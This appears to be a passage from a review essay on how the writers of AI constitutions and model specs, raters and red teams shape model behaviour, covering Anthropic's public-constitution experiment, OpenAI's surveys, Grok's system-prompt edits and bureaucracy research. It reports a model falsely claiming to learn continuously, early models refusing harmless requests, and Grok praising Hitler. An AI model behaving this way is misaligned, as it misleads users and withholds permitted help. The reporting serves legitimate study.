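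The researchers also looked for prompts that would make the two models respond differently. When asked whether the moon landing had been faked, the model trained on the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to take a view. When asked whether dogfights to the death should be banned, the model trained on the public constitution answered yes, and the other changed the subject.

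Some differences between the models can each be traced to a single principle. The public had asked for answers that are "least scary", and the resulting model refused to tell a scary story about death, while the other model told one. The public text also favoured answers that show the model learning from its mistakes. The participants presumably wanted a model that improves, but this principle rewarded the model for saying that it does. When the researchers asked whether it could learn new things, it replied that it was continuously learning and became smarter with more data. The other model correctly said that it did not learn from new experiences.

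These examples are good evidence that a constitution's wording can change a model's answers, but not of how often it does, because two of the researchers wrote the prompts after reading both texts and looking for likely differences.

### One model for each text

Because the two models had the same training apart from the constitution, the experiment gives stronger evidence of the texts' effects than a comparison of two companies' products could. But it used only one text by the public and one by Anthropic, so it cannot establish that the differences between the models came from who wrote the texts. A second group of a thousand Americans might have written a noticeably different constitution, and so might another group of Anthropic employees. A sound comparison would need several texts of each kind.

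It would also need several models trained on each text. Starting both models from the same random seed removes some chance variation, but training can diverge unpredictably once the texts lead to different choices. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell how much bias would differ between two models trained on the same text.

The finished models also depended on decisions unrelated to either text. Early versions were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for having been inappropriate. The team fixed this by giving less weight to the training data on harmlessness, and Anthropic writes that the weighting mattered much more than expected. Technical choices also mattered more than the raters' identity in Ali and colleagues' experiment.

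Anthropic calls using the same prompts for both models "likely a mistake". Many of the prompts probably had nothing to do with accessibility, so the model trained on the public's text would have had few chances to learn its principle about accessibility. The experiment may therefore have understated the effect of the public's text.

The texts also differed in ways that the authors' views don't explain. During training, the model judges answers by individual principles, so an idea that appears in several of them has more influence. To avoid giving some ideas extra weight by accident, Huang and colleagues removed much of the repetition from the public's contributions, for example by merging ten statements about objectivity into four. Anthropic's constitution repeated itself a good deal, and used the word "harmless" six times. If the model trained on Anthropic's text was more cautious, repetition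 may be part of the reason.

This experiment compared the public with a company's employees, so even a perfect version would not have shown whether women or Black Americans would write different rules from men or white Americans. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect privacy and partly to avoid claiming that the participants spoke for their groups.

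The experiment also did not establish how closely a model follows each of its principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated this. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company no longer uses a simple list of this kind. The new document, by Askell and Carlsmith, relies more on the model's judgement, so changing a sentence in it might have less effect than adding "least scary" to a list. The commentary *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that the document does not say who must approve changes to it.

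### OpenAI's survey

OpenAI asked the public about answers instead of rules. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people, which informed some changes to the spec. *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a larger effort with about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

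Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained the ranking and rated possible criteria for a good answer. They never had to read the Model Spec. Ranking answers avoids a weakness of the Anthropic experiment, whose participants voted for principles without seeing how a model would apply them. Someone who had seen the scary-story refusal might not have voted for "least scary".

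OpenAI compared the participants' views with the Model Spec by giving the Spec to its GPT-5 Thinking model and having it rank the same answers. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

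The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret. If it refers to pairs of answers, ranking them at random would produce 50 percent agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model had been trained on human preferences before it was given the Model Spec, so its rankings might have matched people's nearly as often without the text. Having the same model rank the answers with no specification, or with a different company's, would help show how much of the agreement is due to the Model Spec.

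An average also doesn't show whether the same participants disagree each time. If 80 percent agree with the ranking on every question, the other 20 percent could be different people each time or always the same people. If they are always the same people, the Model Spec would suit most participants perfectly and the rest not at all. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them to future research.

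### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into proposals for the Model Spec. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, suggested new wording and kept the suggestions that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote the proposals, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed. For example, participants wanted the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent.

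OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, considering the public's preferences alongside safety policy, planned product changes and risks that participants couldn't see in a single answer. One adopted change concerned political persuasion. The Model Spec already allowed general persuasive content, and in the October 2025 version OpenAI (2025) clarified that this includes political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or candidate.

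Many participants also wanted the model to tailor political content to particular people or groups. OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. The October text still forbids a letter designed to persuade 32-year-old Black men to support abortion bans, but allows a persuasive speech for the general public. This rule deliberately makes the model's answers depend on who is being discussed. A paired-prompt test that added a race and an age to the request would detect a difference in treatment, even though the model would be following its specification.

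Participants also largely supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that change pending more research and product work. In October the Model Spec still ruled out erotica in most contexts and said the company was exploring a "grown-up mode". According to the spec, the idea came from user and developer feedback after the first version appeared in May 2024. If OpenAI later allows erotica, the survey will therefore be only part of the reason.

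The October text also includes an example of the model criticising conversion therapy for gay and transgender people. This fits the gap on pseudoscience, but OpenAI doesn't connect it to the survey there.

The public's views on these subjects had the most effect where they were close to what the company already intended. In the model of village councils, where a leader's wishes count for a share α of the outcome, α was close to zero for tailored political content. This was partly a result of the process, since OpenAI said it would be less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranking rules, and the rule on political targeting belongs to the highest rank. The rules the public and the company disagreed on most were often the hardest to change.

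There is a reasonable case for such a filter. A participant who judges one persuasive letter can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a different one to each of ten million voters. OpenAI's staff may know more about that risk and about what the model can reliably do. But the review could also protect the company's commercial interests or its staff's opinions, and an outsider who sees only the decisions and brief explanations can't easily tell whether it did.

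OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views. Someone who ranked a blunt political speech first might have liked its style without wanting to change the rules on persuasion. Huang and colleagues also reworded the public's statements, but they started from sentences people had voted on. OpenAI had to infer a general rule from choices between particular answers, which leaves more room for the company's interpretation.

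The survey also didn't measure whether the new wording changed how a model behaved. *SpecEval* (2025), which tested 16 models against their developers' published rules, found that GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules about 79 percent of the time on average, and did worse on avoiding political manipulation. GPT-4.1 came out before the survey, but its results suggest that models can depart from the text on the subject where OpenAI changed it. In March 2026 OpenAI released its own tests, with results for each section of the Model Spec, and reported that compliance had improved over time. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the improvement can't be attributed to a sentence that came from the public.

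### Criteria from the crowd

In January 2026, OpenAI researchers published more of what the participants had said. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset. For each prompt, participants had rated six criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. After removing unusable material, the researchers had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

The full version of CoVal keeps all the criteria, including ones that conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary and another is to explain the Islamic context. The core version keeps at most four criteria for each prompt. A language model, with human review, merges similar criteria and selects the ones with the highest average ratings that don't contradict one another. The core criteria for the Senegal question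 are cultural sensitivity, cited evidence, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, and none of them mentions Islam.

Hitzig and colleagues say that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. This can happen because ratings are averaged. Suppose three of 17 people care enough about a criterion to rate it 10, while the other 14 rate it 0. Its average is 1.8, so it ranks below a criterion that all 17 find mildly useful and rate 3. If two criteria conflict, the less popular one disappears, much as a minority's ratings do in a majority vote.

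In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, and another requires it to avoid expressing personal opinions. Many people would welcome the affirmation, but a parent with conservative religious beliefs might feel that the model had answered a different question. The two criteria are also hard to satisfy together, although the core version is supposed to contain only compatible ones.

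The full version gives unusual views more weight. To score an answer, the researchers multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion that 17 people rated counts only about twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. This particularly affects the criteria that participants added, which each have only one rating because other participants did not see them.

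To test both versions, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people, about 300 of whom had not taken part before, to rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. With either version, raters preferred the answer with the higher CoVal score in a little over 60 percent of individual comparisons. The two versions also put pairs of answers in the same order about 90 percent of the time, so the dropped criteria made little difference to the rankings overall. But minorities could still have lost something. Most raters may have liked an answer that ignored the Islamic context, even if the few people who had asked for that context did not.

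The researchers then scored five models from the GPT-5 family, and all scored well above 50 percent. Models that reason before answering did better than their chat versions, and an internal model that complied more readily with harmful requests did worst. Hitzig and colleagues suggest that CoVal could be used in controlled training experiments, but they did not train a model on the public's criteria in this study. The scores measure how closely existing models matched what participants wanted, but not whether asking them had changed anything.

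## Models whose makers hold different views

Commercial models already come from companies whose staff, owners and governments hold quite different views, so researchers can compare the models without training any of their own. But two companies rarely differ only in who wrote the rules.

### Who writes the specifications

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, dated 21 January 2026, lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors. According to the acknowledgements, Carlsmith wrote much of the material on honesty, concentrations of power and the things Claude must never do, and Chris Olah drafted a large part of the discussion of Claude's nature. Several Claude models commented on drafts and often wrote the first version of a passage. Askell and Carlsmith also thank seventeen people outside Anthropic for detailed comments, including a philosopher, legal scholars, a Catholic bishop and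 a priest.

The two lead authors, Askell and Carlsmith, both have doctorates in philosophy. *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026) reports that Askell has a master's degree from Oxford and a doctorate from New York University, and worked at OpenAI before joining the group that founded Anthropic. If philosophers tend to overlook something, a team led by two of them is less likely to catch it.

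Critics argue that the authors' opinions matter more because the document leaves so much to judgement. Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, describe it as mostly broad standards, with few clear-cut rules. Sibarium (2026), in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, written for the conservative Washington Free Beacon, therefore examines its writers' beliefs about morality. The question is reasonable, but an author's beliefs affect users only if training on the text passes them on to the model.

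Joe Carlsmith described some of those steps in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, speaking for himself and not for Anthropic. Very few people write these documents, though many others at the company comment on them. Decisions are "pretty informal" and go through the ordinary hierarchy of a private company. The authors have a lot of discretion, in the sense used when describing bureaucracies.

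The people who wrote Claude's constitution share their influence over its behavior with the model itself. Anthropic uses the constitution mainly to create and grade training data, and it gives much of that work to Claude. If the constitution asks Claude to be ethical, "ethical" means in practice whatever Claude takes it to mean while producing the data. The authors rely on this deliberately. Carlsmith thinks models already understand ordinary morality from human writing, and that strict rules often make them behave worse. Two other authors who also wrote "be ethical" would have got much the same result from the same model.

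Some of the training methods are secret, so outsiders can't check how much of the document carries over into the trained model. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, objects that Anthropic's presentation of the document plays down where the power to shape the model lies.

Other companies have made this kind of scrutiny harder. OpenAI credits dozens of contributors to its Model Spec. To check models against their makers' rules, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's specification in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, because it was then the only detailed one published. Google and xAI had published no equivalent text or list of authors.

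### Models from different countries

If makers' views affect their models, the effect should be easiest to see when comparing models from countries as different as China and the United States. Two studies tested for this effect, and their conclusions seem to contradict each other.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested 19 models, including six from the United States, four from China, three from Russia and two from Arab countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in whichever of the six official UN languages it supported. In a new conversation, the same model rated how the writer of each description probably viewed the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The researchers used this method instead of asking for opinions because models answer opinion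 questions inconsistently.

The researchers tagged each person with causes such as human rights or nationalisation, and averaged the ratings for each of 61 tags. A scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 54.7 percent of the variation. Western models gave relatively positive ratings to people associated with equality and minority groups. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favourably than the American models did.

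That last comparison changes two things at once, the maker's country and the language. Buyl and colleagues found that language alone produced similar differences. The same model gave answers more critical of the West in Russian than in English. A company could train its model differently in each language, but a simpler explanation is that Russian and English texts describe the same people differently. The country effect may also partly reflect the scoring, since each model graded its own descriptions. A Chinese model and an American one could write equally neutral paragraphs about a Soviet leader but give their own paragraphs different scores.

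A year later, *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people by giving the models two questionnaires that thousands of Chinese and American people had already answered. One has 36 statements about moral values such as loyalty and care. The other is the World Values Survey, from which the study used 19 questions about whether actions such as divorce or the death penalty can be justified.

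To compare a model with a person, they first put both sets of ratings on a common scale, so that someone who gives high ratings to everything doesn't look different for that reason alone. They then calculated

similarity = Σ mᵢhᵢ / √(Σ mᵢ² × Σ hᵢ²)

where mᵢ and hᵢ are the model's and the person's ratings of item i, measured from their own averages. This is the ordinary correlation coefficient. It is 1 if the two rank and space the items in the same way, and 0 if their ratings are unrelated.

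All the models resembled Americans more than Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, their similarity to Americans was about 0.30 higher, and this gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.18, with no detectable difference between Chinese and American models.

Haslett and colleagues also tried asking in Chinese and telling the models that they were Chinese. The table shows how much similarity to a participant rose when each feature matched the participant's nationality:

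| Feature that matched | Moral questionnaire | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the questions | 0.017 | 0.042 |
| Nationality the model was told to assume | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| Country of the company that made the model | 0.004 | 0.008 |

On both questionnaires, the language of the questions mattered at least four times as much as the company's country. The small effect of the country is uncertain because there were only ten models from each country, and the main World Values Survey analysis excluded five of the twenty because they refused to answer questions such as whether abortion is justifiable.

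The models' answers leaned toward the Americans' because of a few subjects. The models and the Americans put more weight on care for others than the Chinese participants did, and found homosexuality and casual sex easier to justify and corporal punishment harder. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did, although the American participants found it more justifiable than the Chinese participants did.

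### Why the two findings are compatible

Buyl and colleagues measured how models' answers differ from one another, while Haslett and colleagues measured how close models' answers are to people's. Suppose Americans rate the justifiability of some action at 8 out of 10 on average and Chinese people rate it at 3. If American models give it 8 and Chinese models give it 7, the Chinese models are closer to Chinese opinion than the American models are, but still much closer to American opinion. A method like Buyl and colleagues' would detect the one-point difference between the models, while one like Haslett and colleagues' would mainly detect the four-point gap between the Chinese models and Chinese opinion.

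The subjects were different too. Chinese rules require models to embody socialist values, and a company that has to satisfy a regulator will probably worry more about an answer on a Hong Kong dissident than one on divorce. Haslett and colleagues couldn't test the more sensitive subjects in the World Values Survey because it had no answers from Chinese participants to some questions about security and political regimes, so their study left out some of the questions on which Chinese models would be most likely to differ.

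The models' lean toward American views on private morality probably has little to do with anyone's intentions. Haslett and colleagues point out that about half of the text on the web is in English. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the output of OpenAI's models, which would pass on American habits. Developers everywhere also train models to be harmless, and on the moral questionnaire avoiding harm is much the same as care. But companies don't publish their training data, so these explanations are guesses.

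Buyl and colleagues found significant differences among American models on progressive values, broadly in line with their makers' reputations. Google's Gemini was well toward the progressive end of the scale. National law and the language of the prompts can't easily explain these differences between models from the same country. But the companies also differed in their data, customers and training methods, and the researchers had no information about who had written each company's rules.

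### Grok's instructions in 2025

The clearest evidence that a few lines of text can change a model's behaviour comes from Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Like other chatbots, Grok receives a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before each conversation. A constitution used in training affects only the models trained on it, but an edit to a system prompt takes effect immediately, so observers can compare a model's behaviour before and after the edit.

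In February 2025, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the line, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. If Babuschkin was right, someone new from a rival company wrote an instruction that protected xAI's owner, which few people would have predicted from that person's background.

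On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about other things, such as baseball. xAI said that someone, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Musk, who was born in South Africa, had made similar claims, but xAI's explanation did not connect him with the change. The company then started publishing Grok's system prompts.

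The published prompt changed again in early July. New lines instructed Grok to assume that subjective views in the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line about politically incorrect claims, and many people assumed that line had caused the posts.

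xAI later gave a different explanation. It said that a software update had restored a set of old instructions for 16 hours. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, so it had echoed extremist users. xAI said the underlying language model was not to blame, and that it had identified the responsible lines through experiments. If so, this is close to a controlled test of the wording, although outsiders have only the company's account of it.

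The New York Times measured less dramatic changes by asking Grok 41 political questions. By 11 July, its answers to more than half had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, while about a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left. Whoever edited the instructions could evidently change Grok's politics, but not very precisely.

None of this shows that the writers' backgrounds mattered. Grok would have responded in the same way to the same words, whatever the politics of the person who typed them. A writer's background could affect which words they think of and whether they notice a dangerous line before it goes live, but xAI has disclosed almost nothing about either. The May incident also suggests that access to the prompt can matter more than the make-up of the team, since one person apparently changed it without approval.

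### How closely models follow the text

A specification of many pages leaves much more open than a system prompt, which is a short set of direct instructions. Zhang and colleagues tried to find these gaps. They had AI models write requests that set two values against each other, drawing on a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. A model can do as the user asks or warn that the promise is unsound.

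Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered more than 300,000 requests, and another program scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. The researchers measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, using whichever value divided the models more. Over 70,000 of the requests produced substantial disagreement across most of the models.

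Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. Three AI judges read the whole text and decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. An answer failed if they considered it a violation or ambiguous.

| | Random sample of requests | Requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed strongly |
|---|---|---|
| All five models passed | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed | 23.9% | 82.1% |
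| All five failed | 1.1% | 5.1% |

These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to be difficult. If the rules are clear and five models give very different answers, at least one should usually comply. Zhang and colleagues therefore take the higher rate of complete failure in the last row as a sign that the rules conflict, and they found several contradictions when they read the cases. Some of the increase may instead come from harder requests, which could both divide the models and lead them all to make mistakes.

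In other cases the models gave very different answers and all of them passed. The text permitted several kinds of behaviour, and something else determined which one users got. Any two judges reached the same verdict only about 70 percent of the time, and their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42. Many of the disagreements came from different readings of the same sentence, so Carlsmith's concern about interpretation arises in practice. If Claude, Gemini and an OpenAI model can interpret the same rule differently, which model a company uses to apply the rule during training may matter as much as who writes it.

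Where the rules were ambiguous, Claude models put more weight on ethical responsibility, Gemini on emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok on efficiency. These differences don't clearly reflect the companies' characters, since OpenAI and xAI have very different owners but their models fell into the same group. A Claude model identified the values in the answers, so the labels may partly reflect how that model classifies what is ethical.

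Models from the same company can also differ a good deal. After removing similar requests, Zhang and colleagues still had 9,245 on which Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were at least three points apart on the seven-point scale. If a gap between Claude and Grok is no larger than the gap between two Claude models, it may have nothing to do with the makers' views.

### What differs between makers

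Any comparison between two companies' products mixes the effects of at least five differences. The companies have different specifications and train on different data. They may answer to different governments. One may sell mostly to businesses and the other to users of a social network, and those two groups want different things from a chatbot. The companies' owners have different interests and opinions, and can overrule the people who write the specification.

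| Comparison | Text of the rules | Training data | Law | Customers | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differ | Differ |
| Two American companies | Differs | Differs | Mostly the same | Differ somewhat | Differ |
| Two models from one company | Mostly the same | Differs somewhat | Same | Differ somewhat | Same |
| Grok just before and after an edit | Differs | Same | Same | Same | Same |

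The last row comes closest to isolating the effect of the text, but not the effect of who wrote it, because nobody compared what different people would have written for the same purpose.

Testing more models from the same companies would not make it clearer why the companies' models differ. Carlsmith counts three or four leading AI companies, and four companies provide only three independent comparisons, too few to estimate the separate effects of five factors. More models would only make each company's average more precise.

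## Which mechanisms carry over from bureaucracies to AI teams

Comparing companies' finished models cannot isolate the effect of who wrote the rules. Another approach is to ask why an official's background matters in a bureaucracy, and whether the same cause could apply to a team that drafts a specification, rates a model's answers or tests the model. Scholars of public administration asked a similar question before language models existed, because computers had already taken over many officials' decisions.

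### Where officials' discretion went

Student grants in the Netherlands used to depend heavily on which official handled the application. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes officials who gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for university. The agency then brought in computers, and by the early 1980s officials could only accept or reject the computer's proposal. After a new law in 1986, they only typed in the forms, and an official looked at a case only if the student objected.

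A woman behind the desk might have questioned the reasoning about sewing, but after 1986 she would have had nothing to decide. Bovens and Zouridis argue that her discretion had moved to the system designers, legal staff and IT experts who turned the law into steps a computer could follow. They had to define the law's vague terms, and their definitions applied to every student at once. An administrative court later rejected how they had translated the rules on travel expenses.

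Bovens and Zouridis limited their argument to large agencies that handle thousands of similar cases, and left open whether it applies to teaching, nursing or policing. A law that grants a payment when parents' income is below a threshold is much easier to program than one that lists interests for an official to weigh. Anthropic's constitution mostly resembles the second kind, and a language model must do some of the weighing itself to apply it.

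AI agents exercise discretion of their own, according to Kozachek and Srivastava's *Read and Ignore* (2026). They gave ten models the files of invented public bodies, such as a hospital planning its ward staffing. Given open-ended instructions such as "Do what you want", the models produced a document or set themselves a task in 0 to 90 percent of runs, depending on the model. Asking them to look at the files and see what needed doing made almost no difference. Explicitly asking for a summary raised the overall share of such runs from 19 to 86 percent.

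Most of these models were small and were given the instructions at the start of a run rather than in training. Still, the result suggests that drafters control a model better with specific requests than with general ones. For example, the instruction "tell people the deadline for a complaint" should change more answers than "be fair to people who complain about the police".

The model's own judgement may be a poor substitute for an experienced official's. *Street-Level AI* (2025) tested language models on deciding which homeless people should get help first. The models were inconsistent when they had no explicit information about risk, and they matched neither a formal points system nor the decisions of experienced caseworkers.

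Raters have discretion too. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured it with the 21 example statements used to start Anthropic's public constitution. GPT-4o judged which of two answers each statement favoured. In 15 to 20 percent of pairs the statements conflicted, so somebody had to decide which mattered more. When all the statements that favoured an answer favoured the same one, human raters still chose the other in 29 percent of cases in Anthropic's data and 14 percent in another dataset. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems harsh, because the raters had not been working from those statements and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the pairs.

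Young and Mawhorter (2019) also applied representative bureaucracy to the data that programs learn from. In *Megaphone or Mute Button?*, they reasoned that if officials treat people like themselves more fairly, records of their decisions should contain less bias, and so should a program trained on those records. They planned to test this with the school data that had linked Black teachers to Black children's places in gifted classes. If they are right, teachers may make a program fairer without knowing it exists. For a language model, the equivalent would be the millions of people who wrote its training text, hardly any of whom work for the company.

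### What each mechanism predicts

In the table below, "supported" means researchers have found the effect among people doing that job or in a model trained on their work. "Plausible" means the necessary conditions exist, but the evidence comes from elsewhere or has another good explanation. "Unlikely" means a necessary condition is usually missing. The last two rows list processes that weaken the others.

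| Mechanism | Drafting team | Rater pool | Red team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring an individual | Unlikely: drafters don't handle users' cases | Unlikely: a rating affects the model's answers to everyone | Unlikely: testers report failures and decide nothing for users |
| Knowing a group's circumstances | Plausible: a member can suggest a clause, but nobody has measured the result | Plausible: groups rate differently, but strictness may explain it | Supported: speakers of Asian languages found failures that English speakers would have missed |
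| Changing policy | Plausible: new wording changes models, but nobody has compared drafters from different groups | Supported, but small: training on women's and men's ratings produced slightly different models | Plausible: companies fix some reported failures, but rarely say who found them |
| Contagion | Plausible: drafters discuss one another's wording | Unlikely: raters usually work alone | Plausible: testers can learn from one another's findings |
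| Symbolic effects | Unlikely: few users know who wrote the text | Unlikely: users don't know who the raters are | Unlikely: users rarely hear about testers |
| Socialisation and selection | Plausible: drafters share an employer and often an education | Plausible: raters follow the same instructions, but few make a career at the company | Plausible: many professional testers have similar technical training |
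| Averaging away a minority | Unlikely: one drafter can add a clause | Supported: a majority vote discards the losing side's ratings | Unlikely: one tester's report can be enough |

### Favouring someone and knowing something

A drafter can't favour one user the way a teacher can give one girl extra help. To help a group, a drafter has to write a rule, which colleagues can read and reject. The usual worry about active representation, that officials will quietly bend the rules for their own people, therefore hardly applies to drafting. Even among people who handle individual cases, the evidence for such favours is mixed. In *Simulation-Based Behavioral Experiments on Active Representation*, Maroulis, Bretschneider and colleagues predicted in advance that managers would share more with clients who resembled them, but did not find this effect.

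The best human evidence comes from the Tennessee and Oakland experiments, which measured the effect of meeting a teacher or doctor of the same race. Drafters never meet users, so there is no reason to expect effects of the same size from changing who writes a specification. The village councils are a closer comparison, and the largest retest found no meaningful change in what councils built.

Knowledge carries over better, because someone can write it down. Women having heart attacks often have symptoms that doctors don't expect, and female doctors recognise these symptoms more often. Meier cites a study of emergency rooms in which women with heart attacks also did better under male doctors who worked with female colleagues, including when the symptoms were unusual. If the men learned what to look for from those colleagues, a hospital could put the same information in a checklist, which would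 still help patients after the women had left.

Software teams report similar experiences. In the interviews for *The role of team diversity in AI systems development*, one developer said that a deaf colleague had led the team to rethink how people would interact with its product. Another described adding people with vitiligo, a condition that causes pale patches of skin, to a dataset that had left them out. These are only accounts from 25 people at one company, but they are more convincing than a general statement that diversity helps because they describe specific changes.

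A company can sometimes get this knowledge without hiring someone who has it, by consulting outsiders, as Anthropic did for its constitution, or by asking the model. Claude can probably already explain that complaints against the police have a deadline. A drafter who once missed such a deadline adds the idea that an answer should mention it early. Outsiders can suggest this too, but only if the company thinks to ask them about the police.

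Raters have more trouble passing on what they know, because they usually record only which answer they prefer. Buyl and colleagues examined how much of raters' priorities remains after training. They ranked the 21 statements by how often each prevailed when it conflicted with another, then calculated the share of statement pairs that a model and the human raters ranked in opposite order. This share is 0 percent when the rankings agree completely and about 50 percent when they are unrelated.

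On Anthropic's data, a scoring program built on Llama reversed only 14 percent of the pairs, so it had learned the raters' priorities fairly well. The researchers then used such programs to train two language models, but neither model moved closer to the raters' priorities. The share of pairs reversed rose from 69 to 71 percent for the Llama language model and from 39 to 44 percent for a Mistral model.

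Ali and colleagues, by contrast, found that changing the raters changed how toxic a model's answers were. The two results can both be right, because the studies used different training methods and measured different things. Ali and colleagues scored what their models wrote, while Buyl and colleagues asked theirs which of two answers was better, and a small model may write politely without being able to judge politeness. Still, a company that recruits raters for their knowledge should check whether any of that knowledge reaches the finished model.

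Knowledge should matter more for a red team than for either of the other two, because nobody sees a wrong answer until a tester thinks of the question that produces it. It should matter most when colleagues can't easily imitate it, as with knowledge of a language they don't speak.

### One drafter among ten, or one rater among ten

The drafters' whole job is to change policy. A new clause in a specification resembles the policy changes Meier mentions in bureaucracies, such as ending stop-and-frisk searches or changing how a school uses standardised tests. Raters and testers can also change a company's policy, but indirectly, through a pattern in the ratings or a failure that somebody else decides to fix.

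The size of the group matters here, as well as its make-up. Suppose that one person in ten has had a bad experience with the police and would want answers to mention the complaint deadline. If a company chooses n people at random, the chance that none of them has had that experience is

0.9ⁿ

For ten drafters this is about 35 percent, and for two lead authors it is 81 percent. A pool of a thousand raters will almost certainly include about a hundred such people. But if ten raters vote on each answer, those people will usually be outvoted.

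A small drafting team may miss a point entirely because nobody on the team knows about it, while a large pool of raters may include people who know about it but are outvoted. Adding one person with that knowledge to the drafting team could make a large difference, provided the others listen. Adding fifty such people to a pool of a thousand raters would still leave them outvoted on most answers, so the company would do better to change how it combines the ratings or to ask raters for their reasons.

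Contagion is the mechanism by which one drafter's perspective could influence the others. Several developers in the interviews said they had learned empathy at work, and had become better at imagining how a system would affect people after working beside colleagues with different lives. Male appeal judges also voted differently in discrimination cases when they sat with a woman. Drafting teams have the right conditions for contagion because their members argue over wording and can ask one another what effect a sentence would have. Most raters never talk to another rater, so contagion has little chance to occur. It has more chance in a system like the one Google DeepMind tested, in which an arbiter reads the explanations of two people who disagree.

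Contagion would also make a drafter's influence hard to trace. If a Black drafter's remarks lead a white colleague to rewrite a passage, the document's history will show the change under the white colleague's name. Counting the clauses each person wrote would therefore understate the Black drafter's contribution.

### Knowing who wrote the rules

For people to trust a text more because someone like them wrote it, they need some idea of who wrote it. Research on legislatures suggests that beliefs about representation matter. In *Public Perceptions of Minority Inclusion and Feelings of Political Efficacy*, Clark and Rogers found that Americans who thought their legislature included more women trusted it more, and that those who thought it included more Black members were more likely to feel that government responded to people like them. The causation could run the other way, since people who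 already trust a legislature may think it is more diverse than it is.

Few users could name anyone who wrote a specification, and raters and testers are mostly anonymous, so symbolic effects are unlikely at present.

Studies of how automation changes public attitudes usually compare a machine with a person. *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) applies the theory of representative bureaucracy to automated decisions, and *Humans or Machines* describes a survey experiment in which a city considers using cameras to catch drivers who run red lights. To learn how the drafting team affects attitudes, a researcher would instead have to vary what people are told about who wrote the camera's software.

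A company could produce a symbolic effect on purpose by publicising a diverse drafting team. Users might then trust the model more even if its answers stayed the same. With more trust, they may tell it more and get better advice, but they may just as easily stop checking its advice and miss errors.

### People who have become alike

Women and men at an AI company may think more alike than women and men in general, because the company selects people with similar education and interests, then trains and rewards them in similar ways. Meier notes that nearly every study of who works in bureaucracies finds that people from well-off and educated groups are overrepresented, and more so toward the top. If AI companies are similar, drafting teams will be less varied than rater pools, because fairly senior staff write specifications, while almost anyone with a computer can rate answers.

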